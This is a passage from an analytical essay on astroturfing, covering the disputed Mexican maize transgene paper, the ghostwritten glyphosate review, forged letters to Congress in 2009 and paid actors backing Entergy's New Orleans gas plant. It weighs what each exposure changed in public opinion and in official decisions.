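Murphy and Smetacek wrote about Chapela's motives in the messages that Monbiot quoted, but the objections that damaged the paper concerned his laboratory work. Quist and Chapela had used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The method is so sensitive that a trace of modified maize on a bench or glove can produce a positive result. In *Has GM Corn 'Invaded' Mexico?* (Mann, 2002), Marilyn Warburton, a molecular biologist at an international maize research centre in Mexico, said that a positive result needs repeated checking and then confirmation by another method. Quist and Chapela's paper did not report such checks.

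The claim about scattered genes depended on inverse PCR, which copies the unknown DNA on either side of a known stretch. Quist and Chapela used it to copy the DNA next to the 35S promoter, then compared the results with a database of known sequences. They found many different sequences next to the promoter and concluded that it was in many places in the genome. Kaplinsky, Braun and Lisch argued in *Maize transgene results in Mexico are artefacts* that the method had probably copied unrelated pieces of ordinary maize DNA. Nick Kaplinsky, a Berkeley graduate student, called this a common mistake for people without a background in maize genetics and said he had spotted it in ten minutes.

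At least four research groups sent Nature critical letters in December 2001, and the journal sent them to referees. One referee thought the data too weak to support any of the paper's conclusions and urged Nature to demand a retraction if Quist and Chapela could not supply better tests. Nature gave them four weeks to produce new data, a deadline Quist called "unreasonably short". They repeated the test for the promoter by a different method and stood by their main findings, but conceded that they had misidentified two of the sequences.

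In April 2002 Nature printed two of the critical letters, a reply from Quist and Chapela, and an editorial note. The note described the evidence as "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper" and left readers to judge for themselves. Quist and Chapela never withdrew the paper, and it stayed in the scientific record, although Monbiot called the note a retraction. According to Lepkowski, who wrote an account of the affair for a science policy centre, Chapela thought Nature should have left a peer-reviewed paper to the usual process of letters and follow-up studies, while his critics thought it should never have accepted the paper.

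The letters and the referees' reports are enough to explain the note, though the fake messages may have made the argument nastier and the petition may have put pressure on the editor. Monbiot acknowledged that there "do appear to be methodological problems" with the research but still credited the campaign with bringing it down. The criticism is not unsound just because invented people joined in.

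### Tests that disagreed

Even the paper's harshest critics thought its claim that modified genes had reached Oaxaca was probably true. Kaplinsky called it "kind of an obvious no-brainer", since farmers plant the best seed they can get. He and dozens of other biologists signed an AgBioWorld statement that this kind of gene flow was "both inevitable and welcome". They objected that Quist and Chapela had not shown that it had happened.

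Preliminary tests for the Mexican government gave similar results in early 2002, but the scientists involved warned that they too had relied on PCR. For a careful survey published in 2005, *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico*, Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues sent seeds from 125 fields to commercial laboratories, which tested for the 35S promoter and a second sequence common in modified maize. They had expected to find transgenes but found none, and concluded that modified seeds were absent or extremely rare in those fields in 2003 and 2004.

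In *Transgenes in Mexican maize*, Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2009) went back to the government's samples from 2001. In a first round of tests, ten of 23 sites had at least one positive seedling. They then grew new plants from the same cobs and counted a site only if two laboratories each found the promoter in two separate DNA extractions. Three sites met this standard. Eight of ten positive plants also tested positive on a Southern blot, which is much less prone to false positives and is the kind of confirmation critics had asked for in 2002.

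Other researchers looked beyond those sites. Dyer and colleagues (2009), in *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico*, tested seed from across Mexico for the proteins that inserted genes produce. Rendón-Aguilar, Bernal-Ramírez and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal dynamics of detected transgenes in maize landraces*, followed villages in Oaxaca for a decade.

| Samples collected | Study | What they tested | Result |
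|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Quist and Chapela | 6 cobs | 4 positive |
| 2001 | Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 23 sites, mostly in Oaxaca | 3 positive |
| 2002 | Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 9 sites in Oaxaca | None positive |
| 2002 | Dyer and colleagues | Farmers' seed from across Mexico | About 5 per cent positive |
| 2003–2004 | Ortiz-García and colleagues | 153,746 seeds from 18 places in Oaxaca | None positive |
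| 2004 | Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 60 fields in two places positive in 2001 | 11 positive |
| 2008–2018 | Rendón-Aguilar and colleagues | 1,412 samples from Oaxaca | 24 positive |

A survey of 153,746 seeds can miss modified genes that other people find, because farmers bring in modified seed one field at a time. If one seed in 10,000 were modified and those seeds were spread evenly across the region, the 50,126 seeds that Ortiz-García and colleagues tested from 2003 would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including none. But if all the modified seed were in one field out of every fifty, there would be about a 42 per cent chance that none of the 43 fields sampled in 2003 had any. Testing more seeds from the same fields would not help. When Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues simulated how villagers exchange seed and pollen, the chance that the 2003 survey would detect modified genes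 fell from 99 per cent to 65 per cent.

Both studies include 2004 samples from Santiago Xiacui and Santa María Jaltianguis. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues found the promoter in three of thirty fields in Santiago Xiacui and eight of thirty in Santa María Jaltianguis. Ortiz-García and colleagues sampled five fields in each. At the rates found in the larger sample, a survey of five fields per community would find no positive fields in either about one time in eight by chance, and more often in practice, because most positive fields contained very few modified plants.

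The laboratories also disagreed about what counts as a positive. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues sent ten positive leaf samples to Genetic ID, one of the two companies that had tested seeds for the 2005 survey. Genetic ID first reported nine as negative because it applied a threshold meant for bulk seed. It did detect one modified seed among a thousand, so its work on seeds was probably sound. Even so, *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited* (Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues, 2017) attributes much of the controversy to the lack of agreed methods for testing landraces. The overall pattern is still fairly clear. *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use* (Ayala-Angulo, González and colleagues, 2023) reports that all but one of the monitoring efforts it reviewed had found modified genes, at low frequencies.

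So Quist and Chapela were probably right that modified genes had reached Oaxaca, although their own evidence was weak. None of these surveys supported the claim that the genes had scattered around the genome. Testing for the presence of modified genes also can't show whether they harm the landraces.

### What the exposure did to the dispute

New samples, rather than the exposure of the sockpuppets, restored the finding's credibility, but only years later and for one of the two claims. The finding had lost little credibility among specialists, since Marris (2005), reporting for Nature on the survey that found no modified genes, recalled that few experts had ever questioned the basic finding that some had flowed into Mexican maize.

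The exposure changed what people argued about. In June 2002, Philipkoski described Nature's note as a public relations victory for the industry, but wrote that the way the industry had won it was now "a hotly contested matter". Bivings quietly revised an essay on its website that had explained how to post messages "as an uninvolved third party". The new version advised people to "openly present your identity and position". This was a small gain for honesty, but we can infer little from it about what the firm or its clients did afterwards.

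Scientists who had criticised the paper under their own names did not change their view of it. Wayne Parrott, whom GMWatch quoted in *McHughen senses a conspiracy in biotech's OK Corral*, denied that there had been "any campaign against Chapela". If he had based his criticism of the paper on its data, he had no reason to change it when he learned that Mary Murphy was invented. But on the evidence, he was wrong to deny the campaign.

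Genuine critics also came under suspicion. In 1998 Kaplinsky's department at Berkeley had signed a $25 million research agreement with the Swiss company Novartis, whose agricultural business later became part of Syngenta. Novartis received two of the five seats on the department's research committee and first refusal on licences for a third of the department's discoveries. The agreement was public, unlike the funding of a front group. Chapela still called the people publicly attacking him "the usual suspects", in the pay of industry. Kaplinsky, who said he had never grown a transgenic plant, complained to the East Bay Express that he was saying the same things as before the agreement but people now doubted him: "There's actually nothing I can ever do about that."

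Some of that doubt is reasonable. A department that depends on a seed company may attract people who like the technology and make others reluctant to criticise it. But Kaplinsky's objection was about inverse PCR, and any competent laboratory could check it without knowing who funded his. Much of the suspicion also predated the exposure. On 19 February 2002, about two months before the articles about Murphy and Smetacek began to appear, 144 civil society groups accused the industry of using "intimidatory" techniques to silence scientists. It is therefore hard to say how much the sockpuppets reduced trust in the industry's honest allies. Experimenters have struggled to measure this kind of spillover.

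Monbiot kept the health concern separate from the scandal. He opened the column that traced Smetacek to Monsanto by writing that there was "no compelling evidence" that modified food was worse for health than ordinary food, and that he would eat it rather than starve. He objected to the companies' control over food and to their methods.

### The church group at the 1999 hearing

Two years before the maize paper, the US Food and Drug Administration held three public hearings on modified food, in Chicago, Washington and Oakland. Outside the Washington hearing on 30 November 1999, protesters dressed as monarch butterflies and as a thirty-foot ear of corn. About a hundred members of the Mount Lebanon Baptist Church were also there, carrying signs such as "Biotech saves children's lives" and "Biotech equals jobs". A week later, Petersen (1999) reported in the New York Times that Monsanto had helped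 to pay for the church members' demonstration.

Some protesters said church members had told them they were getting $25 each. Burson-Marsteller, the public relations firm that Monsanto had asked to find supporters of biotechnology, denied paying anyone to demonstrate but admitted it might have paid for the protesters' lunch and a bus. Larry DeNeal, who helped organise the group, said a few people had received $25 because they had bought their own lunch and travelled on their own. A Monsanto spokeswoman called the idea of paying demonstrators "abhorrent" and promised an investigation.

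Neither account settles whether the $25 was a wage or a refund. It is clearer that Monsanto's money was involved, and the placards did not mention it. The event was therefore closer to a real campaign with hidden funding than to a staged protest with hired actors. DeNeal said that many members supported modified crops because they might help feed sub-Saharan Africa, which is an ordinary reason to support them. Edward Walker was speaking figuratively when he remarked that businesses often have to manufacture their own Baptists, but the participants here were actual Baptists and may have sincerely held the opinions they expressed.

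Burson-Marsteller's wider effort shows how a public relations firm can gather such a crowd. Its employees and consultants approached churches, unions and groups for the elderly. One consultant said he had asked eight groups to speak at the Chicago hearing. A Burson subsidiary asked the trade union United Food and Commercial Workers to support biotechnology in Washington, but the union declined. An official who saw only the groups that came would have overestimated such groups' support for the technology.

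At the Oakland hearing two weeks later, about thirty professors and graduate students from Berkeley and Davis demonstrated for biotechnology opposite hundreds of opponents. Pollack (1999), also in the New York Times, noted that many of the supporters belonged to the department with the Novartis agreement. They were experts with their own opinions and known funding. An onlooker could discount their enthusiasm a little because of the money, but would be wrong to treat them as a paid crowd.

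The press reports do not indicate whether exposing the church group changed anyone's view of modified food. It probably should not have changed many people's views, because a hundred people with placards are weak evidence about a crop's safety even when no one has paid them to attend. According to Hileman (1999), in *Memoranda showing internal FDA dissent over regulating genetically engineered foods*, the most striking news from the Washington meeting was a set of internal memos showing strong disagreement among the agency's officials and scientists over how to handle such foods. Unlike the demonstration, the memos bore directly on the underlying concern.

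### The glyphosate review and the experts who cited it

Companies can hide their role in scientific articles, as they can in letter-writing campaigns. Engineers have designed many modified crops to survive glyphosate, a weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of the evidence on glyphosate's safety. Readers long treated it as an independent summary by outside scientists.

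In March 2017 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, unsealed internal Monsanto messages in a lawsuit by farmers and other agricultural workers who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma (KRCU Public Radio, 2017). In one, Monsanto executive William Heydens discussed a new paper that the company might write while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000." *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (Retraction Watch, 2026) gives the fuller text.

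Most astroturfing is never exposed this specifically, in the company's own words and in a public court file. Alexander Kaurov, who works on science and society in New Zealand, and the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes traced the review's continued use in a paper of September 2025. In an article for the magazine Undark the month before, they wrote that public health agencies around the world had cited it "without caveat even after the 2017 revelations", a passage that U.S. Right to Know quotes in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but the finding is easy to check by reading the documents.

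Kaurov and Oreskes, neither of whom is a toxicologist, asked the journal to retract the review, and it did so late in 2025, eight years after the e-mails came out. Kaurov told AgFunderNews, in *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, that they had been studying ghostwriting as a phenomenon and that this "was just a random paper". The retraction notice, which the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle quoted on her blog, described the review as a "hallmark paper" with "a significant impact on regulatory decision-making" for decades.

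The agencies that kept citing the article may not have known about the e-mails, since a library database shows retraction notices alongside an article but not news stories about it. They may also have known and either not cared or judged the content still sound. The citations don't show which, so they are poor evidence that experts kept trusting Monsanto.

Knowing who wrote a review matters more than knowing who wrote a single laboratory report, because a reviewer chooses which studies to include and how much weight to give them. Readers rely on that judgement so they don't have to read everything themselves. If the manufacturer did the choosing, the review loses its value as an independent opinion, though readers can still look up the studies it discusses. The loss is greater when the review is cited repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent review should double the odds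 that a chemical is safe. Five would then multiply the odds by 32. If four of the five merely followed the first, together they should only double the odds, and perhaps raise them by less if the company secretly wrote the first.

None of this shows that glyphosate is dangerous. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, a United Nations body, classified it as a probable cause of cancer, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and others disagreed. *Spinning Science and Silencing Scientists* (2018), a report by House Science Committee Democrats, reproduces a remark by a Monsanto toxicologist from the unsealed files: "You cannot say that Roundup is not a carcinogen." In the next sentence the toxicologist explained that the company had "not done the necessary testing". The remark described a gap in the evidence, which is a reason to do the tests, and did not admit that Roundup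 causes cancer.

After the retraction, a spokesman for the Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that the agency's next glyphosate assessment would not rely on the retracted article, and mentioned a review of more than 6,000 studies (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). If the agency does weigh thousands of studies, losing one review should have little effect on its assessment.

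Not all toxicologists have accepted the retraction. In a July editorial with dozens of signatories, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked the journal to reverse the retraction. One signatory, Helmut Greim, was named in the Monsanto e-mail as someone whose name the company might add to a paper, though the e-mail does not show that he agreed. The publisher of another toxicology journal is investigating two more glyphosate papers whose authors appear in the Monsanto documents. Experts who have worked on the chemical for years seem divided over whether hidden authorship justifies retracting a review or only rereading it.

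### What the opinion polls can show

The American public is much more doubtful about genetically modified food than scientists are. In a Pew Research Center survey published in January 2015, 37 per cent of adults called it safe to eat and 57 per cent called it unsafe. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88 per cent called it safe. Splinter reported that this was the largest gap between the public and scientists on any question in the study.

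Later surveys asked whether modified food was worse for health than other food. In 2016, 39 per cent of Americans thought it was, according to Illinois Public Media's *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take On Food Issues*. By 2018 the figure was 49 per cent, with 44 per cent seeing no difference, as the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours biotechnology, reported in *Half of Americans believe GMOs pose health risks* (2018). The earlier figure of 57 per cent was for people who thought modified food unsafe to eat, which is a different question, so the three figures do not show that worry fell and then rose. An international Pew survey in 2020 found that a median of 13 per cent of people called modified food safe, with a high of 31 per cent in Australia, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds, but public still skeptical* (2020).

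Pacific Standard's *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* reported that Americans in 2016 trusted scientists and small farmers more than food industry leaders, and that only 14 per cent thought almost all scientists agreed that modified food was safe. The Pew Research Center (2016) found that only three in ten thought the best available evidence often influenced scientists' findings on the subject. Ghostwriting would justify that suspicion, but the public expressed it before the judge unsealed the Monsanto e-mails.

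The e-mails may have contributed to the rise from 39 to 49 per cent, but the surveys can't establish this. The e-mails came out between the two surveys, and if people had been relying on a company's false reassurance, exposing it would probably worry them more. But the e-mails concerned a weedkiller, not the food itself, and nobody asked respondents whether they had heard of them. Even when pollsters do ask what people have heard, the answers are hard to interpret. In the 2016 survey, half of those who had heard a lot about modified food thought it bad for health, against 39 per cent of everyone. News coverage may have worried them, or they may have sought it out because they were already worried.

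These surveys cannot show how the maize exposure affected public opinion, because the earliest of them came more than a decade later. The 2018 figures do point to a broader source of worry than any scandal over crops. People who saw more risk in food additives also tended to think genetically modified food was worse for health, and about half the public thought that eating additives over many years posed a serious risk to the average person.

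## Climate and energy: forged letters in 2009 and hired actors in New Orleans

Like Mary Murphy and Andura Smetacek, the fake citizens in two American energy disputes defended a technology against people who feared it. In 2009 a subcontractor for the coal industry sent Congress forged letters about a climate bill. In 2017 and 2018 a subcontractor for an electricity company hired actors to support a gas-fired power plant in New Orleans. A public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, was the middleman both times. Both sponsors wanted to calm a concern, so exposure should have left people at least as worried as before. Official investigators questioned many of those involved, so the evidence about who knew what is better than in the crop disputes.

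### Letters from people who had not written them

In June 2009 the House of Representatives was about to vote on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called the Waxman-Markey bill. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold tradable permits for their emissions, which would have made electricity from coal more expensive. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a trade association whose funders included Peabody Coal and the Southern Company, wanted a ceiling on permit prices. The coalition had employed Hawthorn for about ten years and paid it more than $7 million in 2008.

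Hawthorn hired Bonner & Associates, a firm that generated letters to lawmakers, on about 10 June for $43,500. Bonner was to find veterans', minority and older people's organisations in seven congressional districts that would write to their representatives. Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner's Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009) reports that the contract was verbal and that a Hawthorn e-mail headed "Ready to Rumble" listed seven Democrats who might be pressed to vote against the bill. Steve Miller, the coalition's president, later testified that the coalition had sought only to change the bill, never to defeat it. His testimony is in the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the transcript of a hearing held on 29 October 2009 and the source for most of what follows.

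Bonner hired temporary staff for the job. On 12 June, his first day, one of them forged five letters from the Charlottesville, Virginia, branch of the NAACP, using the organisation's seal and invented signatories. He forged more over the next few days. One letter was in the name of a defunct Charlottesville branch of the American Association of University Women, which did not campaign on energy. It carried the name of the branch's dead historian and the home address of a past president. Others were in the names of a Hispanic community network, two organisations for older people and, according to Roll Call's *Investigators Find Another Forged Climate Change Letter* (2009), a post of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation.

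Bonner sent Congress 58 letters in all. The firm identified 12 as forgeries, and the coalition's lawyers doubted two more. By the hearing, both Miller and Jack Bonner, its founder, accepted that at least 13 were forged, according to Inside Climate News' *Congress Grills Coal Group ACCCE Over Failure to Disclose Forged Letters*. The forgeries went to three Democrats: Tom Perriello of Virginia, and Kathy Dahlkemper and Christopher Carney of Pennsylvania.

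Perriello would have learned nothing from a coal company's complaint about the bill, but a complaint from a local NAACP branch would have surprised him, because the national organisation supported much of the bill and opposed weakening it. A reasonable person gives more weight to objections from unexpected sources, so a forger gains most by using the name of a group that readers expect to disagree with the forger's position.

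### Four days before the vote

Bonner discovered the forgeries through its own checks on 22 June, four days before the House vote. The firm dismissed the man and told Hawthorn, which told the coalition, but nobody told the three members of Congress before the vote. Bonner's staff telephoned the vice president of the Charlottesville NAACP three days after the vote. They first tried Perriello's and Dahlkemper's offices on 1 July and got through on 13 July. They never contacted Carney's office, according to Roll Call's *Probe of Forged Letters Expands* (2009).

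Perriello's office first heard about the forgery from the Hispanic network, Creciendo Juntos, after Bonner had apologised to the network. His staff then noticed similar wording in other letters and found the five from the supposed NAACP branch. The NAACP's Washington office knew nothing until a news outlet asked for its reaction on 31 July.

Jack Bonner blamed a single rogue employee and said he had not known when the vote would take place. Lisa Maatz of the university women's association doubted this, because a firm paid to influence a vote has to know when to stop. Edward Markey, who chaired the committee and had co-sponsored the bill, thought the coalition had stayed silent because that suited it. Miller said the coalition had asked Hawthorn to have Bonner make the calls, and had been wrong to rely on that. The delay fits Markey's suspicion, but it could also have happened because each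 contractor in the chain left the awkward call to the next.

The sponsor and its contractors bore most of the consequences. The coalition reprimanded and fined three of its executives, including Miller, refused to pay Bonner, and reopened bidding on its main grassroots contract. Committee investigators also examined the coalition's spending on influencing the public, which Markey said it had not reported as lobbying. Miller answered that the coalition had disclosed the spending on its tax return, as the law required.

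The forgeries were exposed too late to change any votes. The House passed the bill 219 to 212, according to The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote*. Perriello voted for it, and Dahlkemper and Carney voted against. Whether the letters swayed either of them is unknown, but the letters could not have decided the result. The bill would have failed only if four supporters had switched, and just one of the three recipients was a supporter. Earlier exposure could have added at most two votes to the majority. The bill later died in the Senate.

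### Suspicion of honest letters

Several witnesses worried more about the credibility of genuine advocates than about the vote. Perriello said that if members of Congress had to wonder whether each letter was real, people who sincerely opposed the bill would suffer too. Candice Miller, a Michigan Republican, said her office had received about 10,000 messages on the bill, roughly 70 per cent against it, and that it was sometimes hard to know whether a group was genuine. Maatz said members of her association who visited Congress now feared that staff would not believe them.

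The people who expressed these fears had a reason to press them, and nobody measured how much trust was lost. The forgeries justified distrust of Bonner's letters. If 13 of 58 were forged, any one of them had about a 22 per cent chance of being false. But the forgeries gave no new reason to doubt a letter that a constituent had written without a consultant's help. Perriello seems to have agreed, since he told the committee he would go on treating his constituents' opinions as legitimate. He could also check letters quickly, because he often telephoned the groups whose names the forger had used. He thought it "a little naive" to expect that those conversations would not happen. Newspaper readers who hear that "community groups" oppose a bill can't check the claim this way.

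The committee's senior Republican, James Sensenbrenner, pointed out that the other side had also used impersonation. That autumn an activist group called the Yes Men had booked a room at the National Press Club in the name of the US Chamber of Commerce and announced that the Chamber was changing its position on the bill. Reuters and other news organisations ran the story. Sensenbrenner wanted both hoaxes condemned equally, which is fair as a complaint about conduct.

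### Energy Citizens

In August 2009, while members of Congress were home for the recess, the oil industry organised rallies against the climate legislation. On 12 August Greenpeace (2009) wrote to Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, enclosing a leaked memo about a campaign called "Energy Citizens". The memo asked member companies to help recruit employees, retirees and contractors for the rallies. Democracy Now! counted rallies in 22 cities, while The Hindu reported 20 in 20 states and quoted Gerard calling the plan "sensitive". The Institute replied that it wanted to "energise people and show them that they are not alone".

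The leak did not stop the rallies. More than 3,000 people attended one in Houston that the industry supported with money and logistics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Energy and climate rallies*. Unlike the Charlottesville letters, this was a real campaign with hidden or partly hidden funding. Oil workers had good reason to fear a law that would make oil more expensive, and many would probably have said so at rallies openly run by their employers. The memo mattered to anyone who had taken the crowd as a sample of the general public, but people who had assumed it was made up of oil workers had little reason to change their view.

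Greenpeace also argued that the rallies seemed intended to defeat climate regulation, contrary to the public positions of several of the Institute's prominent members. Exposing a trade association's campaign can embarrass companies that have publicly taken a different position.

### What Americans believed about warming

The letters and the rallies focused on the cost of addressing climate change, not on whether the planet was warming. Bonner's training notes suggested asking people what would happen if their electricity bill doubled. Bonner said Hawthorn had supplied that line, but Miller denied that either Hawthorn or the coalition had. Under questioning, Miller accepted that no valid analysis showed the climate bill would double rates, though he maintained, citing government studies, that effective climate legislation would raise prices somewhat.

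Americans nevertheless became less convinced that the earth was warming. In April 2008, 71 per cent told the Pew Research Center there was solid evidence that the earth had been getting warmer over the past few decades. In October 2009, about two months after the forged letters and the oil memo became public, the figure was 57 per cent, and a year later it was 59 per cent. If the exposures made anyone more worried, the effect was too small to see against whatever was pushing opinion the other way.

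At least three other things were pushing public opinion in the same direction. The country was in recession for much of the period, and unemployment rose from about 5 per cent at the first survey to about 10 per cent at the second. People afraid for their jobs have a motive to doubt a problem whose solution might cost them more. Party leaders were also changing their message. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, had favoured a cap on emissions with tradable permits, but by the 2009 hearing Sensenbrenner was calling the policy "cap-and-tax". Voters who don't follow climate science closely often take their view from politicians they trust. In November 2009 hackers released e-mails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, in England, which critics presented as proof of manipulated data. The e-mails cannot explain the fall that Pew had already measured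 in October, but they came out within weeks of the congressional hearing, so no later national survey can separate the effects of the two.

A small effect of exposing the forgery could easily go undetected in such figures. If one adult in ten heard about the forged letters, and one in five of those became convinced that the earth was warming, the national figure would rise by two points, which is less than the margin of error in a typical survey of 1,500 people. To detect that change, pollsters would have had to ask the same people before and after the news and record who had heard it. There is also reason to expect a small effect, since Cho and colleagues found that sceptical claims about the climate influenced students even when the website named Exxon Mobil as its funder.

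### Hiring a crowd in New Orleans

New Orleans offers a better test of whether exposure changes a decision, because the officials had a chance to reconsider. The city council regulates the electricity company, Entergy New Orleans, and decides whether it may build a plant and charge customers for it. In June 2016 the company applied to build a 226-megawatt gas plant in New Orleans East, where many Black and Vietnamese American residents live. It first argued that the city needed more power. When forecasts of demand fell, it proposed a 128-megawatt version and argued that the plant would protect the city if transmission lines failed. Opponents replied that upgrading the lines would cost far less and not pollute the neighbourhood.

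Entergy tried to find supporters. Its contractors wrote speeches for types of resident, such as "a single mother of three", sometimes before they found anyone who matched. Company staff also planned a letter asking charities that Entergy funded for help. One manager told investigators that they had talked to everyone they could but "most people didn't want to come". These details come from a report the council later commissioned, as described in The Lens' *Entergy investigators*.

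Two weeks before a public hearing on 16 October 2017, Charles Rice, the chief executive of Entergy New Orleans, asked a colleague how many people Hawthorn could supply. She said 50, plus ten speakers. "If Hawthorn can get more people I will pay," he wrote, adding that this was "war". Hours later the offer rose to 75 people and ten speakers, all in matching T-shirts, for $29,000 instead of $23,000, and Rice accepted. Hawthorn's chairman told investigators that the two companies had also discussed "cut-outs", his word for front groups.

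Hawthorn passed the work to Crowds on Demand, a Los Angeles company whose website offered "talented and well-spoken individuals" to speak at council meetings. Its recruiter, Garrett Wilkerson, advertised on Facebook to people in the local film industry. The job paid $60 to attend and $200 to speak, and would-be speakers auditioned by sending a video of themselves arguing for something. Wilkerson sent them more than 30 talking points, wrote speeches from the ones they picked, and had recruits sign agreements not to tell anyone about the pay. The Lens' *Actors were paid to support Entergy's power plant* bases this account on interviews with the actors and screenshots of the messages. About 100 people accepted payment, according to WWNO (2018).

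At the rates the actors described, 75 attendees and ten speakers would have cost roughly $6,500, less than a quarter of what Rice agreed to pay. His price was high for recruiting supporters who were supposed to be unpaid, but it does not prove that he knew about the payments, because finding and transporting genuine volunteers also costs money.

Besides supporting the plant, the hired recruits arrived early with instructions to take the seats before protesters could, and the chamber was soon full. Of the 99 speaker cards handed in that day, 47 were for the plant and 32 against. Danil Faust, a candidate for the state legislature, and others could not get in at first. When he did, he saw his close friend Keith Keough in an orange T-shirt, and Keough put a finger to his lips. Keough later told him about the pay, and Faust began accusing Entergy in public meetings. In response, Wilkerson told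 his recruits to avoid Faust.

Paid supporters also attended the meeting on 21 February 2018 at which the council's utility committee voted four to one for the plant. The full council approved it six to one on 8 March. Nobody was paying supporters by then, and Susan Guidry, the only committee member to vote no, noticed how few came.

### The investigation and the fine

The Lens, a New Orleans news site, published its story in early May 2018, two months after the approval. Entergy at first denied paying anyone or authorising anyone else to do so. Within a week, the company announced that Hawthorn had hired Crowds on Demand and that it had cut ties with Hawthorn. By 18 May the council was requiring speakers at its meetings to disclose any compensation, according to The Lens.

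The council's investigators, led by a former federal prosecutor, concluded in October that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the actors. They found that the company had received allegations of paid support as early as 23 October 2017. They also complained that it had handed over about 1,200 documents late and was still withholding text messages, and that executives remembered remarkably little about recent events.

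Entergy (2018) replied that nothing in the report showed that its employees knew about the paid actors, though it accepted that they should have known. It complained that the investigators had left out e-mails from March 2018 in which it twice asked Hawthorn about the rumours and was assured that nobody had been paid. The e-mails weaken the case that Entergy knew all along, but they date from about five months after the first allegations. The phrase "knew or should have known" covers both dishonesty and carelessness, and the evidence The Lens reported proves carelessness much more clearly than dishonesty.

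On 31 October 2018 the council announced a $5 million fine, its largest ever. In January 2019 it introduced resolutions to cancel the approval and start again. Helena Moreno, who chaired the utility committee, supported a second look because of "the fog of distrust" after the scandal (Moreno, 2019, *Responsible and Fair*). She also warned that Entergy had already spent at least $96 million on the plant, which customers might have to repay even if the city scrapped it. On 30 January Entergy had offered to settle by paying the $5 million, putting its managers through ethics training and adopting a code designed to prevent astroturfing (Entergy, 2019).

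On 21 February 2019 the council voted unanimously for the $5 million fine and let the plant go ahead, ending the attempt to cancel it. Members said the plant was still needed, according to Audacy's *New Orleans City Council fines Entergy $5 million*. Utility Dive noted that the final terms closely matched Entergy's offer. They also required a council review if the plant's cost rose above $211 million. The Lens had estimated the company's built-in profit on the plant at about $23 million, more than four times the fine.

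### What the courts decided

Community and environmental groups brought two lawsuits. In the first, they argued that the council had broken the state's Open Meetings Law by keeping residents out. In June 2019 Judge Piper Griffin agreed and voided the approval. She did not think the council had done anything wrong, but said citizens "have to believe in the process and trust the process", as quoted in *Follow the Lawsuit* (2020) by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, one of the plant's main opponents.

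In February 2020, in *Deep South Center for Environmental Justice*, the Louisiana Fourth Circuit Court of Appeal upheld half of that ruling. It agreed that the committee had broken the law at its February 2018 meeting. Guards had kept out about 50 to 60 people while the paid supporters stayed in their seats after speaking, and the committee had changed its published rules on who could comment. But the court restored the approval because the committee only makes recommendations and the full council had broken no rule at its own meeting in March. Everyone who waited at that meeting got a chance to speak.

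The second suit challenged the approval itself. In April 2020 the Louisiana Fourth Circuit Court of Appeal held in *Alliance for Affordable Energy* that the council had reasonably weighed the evidence, including evidence on transmission upgrades. The plant began operating on 31 May 2020, while opponents were asking the state's Supreme Court to overturn the first appeal ruling.

### Why the plant survived the scandal

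The simplest explanation is that the hired crowd had not persuaded the council. Moreno noted that under the city code, public comment is not part of the evidence in utility cases. If members approved the plant because of engineering testimony, learning that the crowd was fake gave them no reason to doubt that testimony. Wilkerson had told a recruit that "the council already supports it". Guidry, however, thought the crowd had made a "phenomenal" difference to public opinion.

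Opponents attributed the council's continued support for the plant to its ties to Entergy. In a 2015 settlement with the city, which the council's own advisers had helped to negotiate, Entergy had promised to pursue at least 120 megawatts of new generating capacity in New Orleans. The Lens' *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant* (2019) reported that two council members had received donations from the company's political action committee while in the state legislature, one had worked for the company, and another ran a charity that had received at least $27,625 from it, partly for work on the campaign for the plant. The appeal court found no credible evidence that the council had decided in advance. Even so, a resident could reasonably find these ties more troubling than the actors, who had no vote on the plant. By early 2019, the money already spent gave the council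 another reason to continue, whatever had persuaded its members a year earlier.

The scandal hurt Entergy's reputation more than it hurt its plant. Rice stepped down as chief executive in August 2018 and moved to the company's legal department. Moreno wrote that Entergy's "word and assurances are not enough anymore", and in 2021 the New Orleans City Council still cited the paid-actors inquiry when it opened an investigation into a blackout. In 2019 the council also fined the company $1 million over power cuts and lowered its allowed profit, but the inquiry into the power cuts had begun under the previous council, so the scandal does not fully explain those decisions. A judge later sided with Entergy over the fine, according to Audacy's *Entergy warns council of 'expensive litigation' if $1M outage fine reinstated*.

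Residents of New Orleans East had opposed the plant because of pollution before anyone knew about the actors, and they made the same argument at the 2019 vote. Their opposition therefore cannot show whether the exposure made anyone else more worried. The exposure did give the council better information about public support. Entergy had first looked for real supporters and found few who would come, which suggests that genuine support was small. This inference is limited, because some people in orange shirts may have been unpaid and satisfied customers rarely attend utility hearings.

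## Real concerns paid for by a competitor: coal pollution and TikTok

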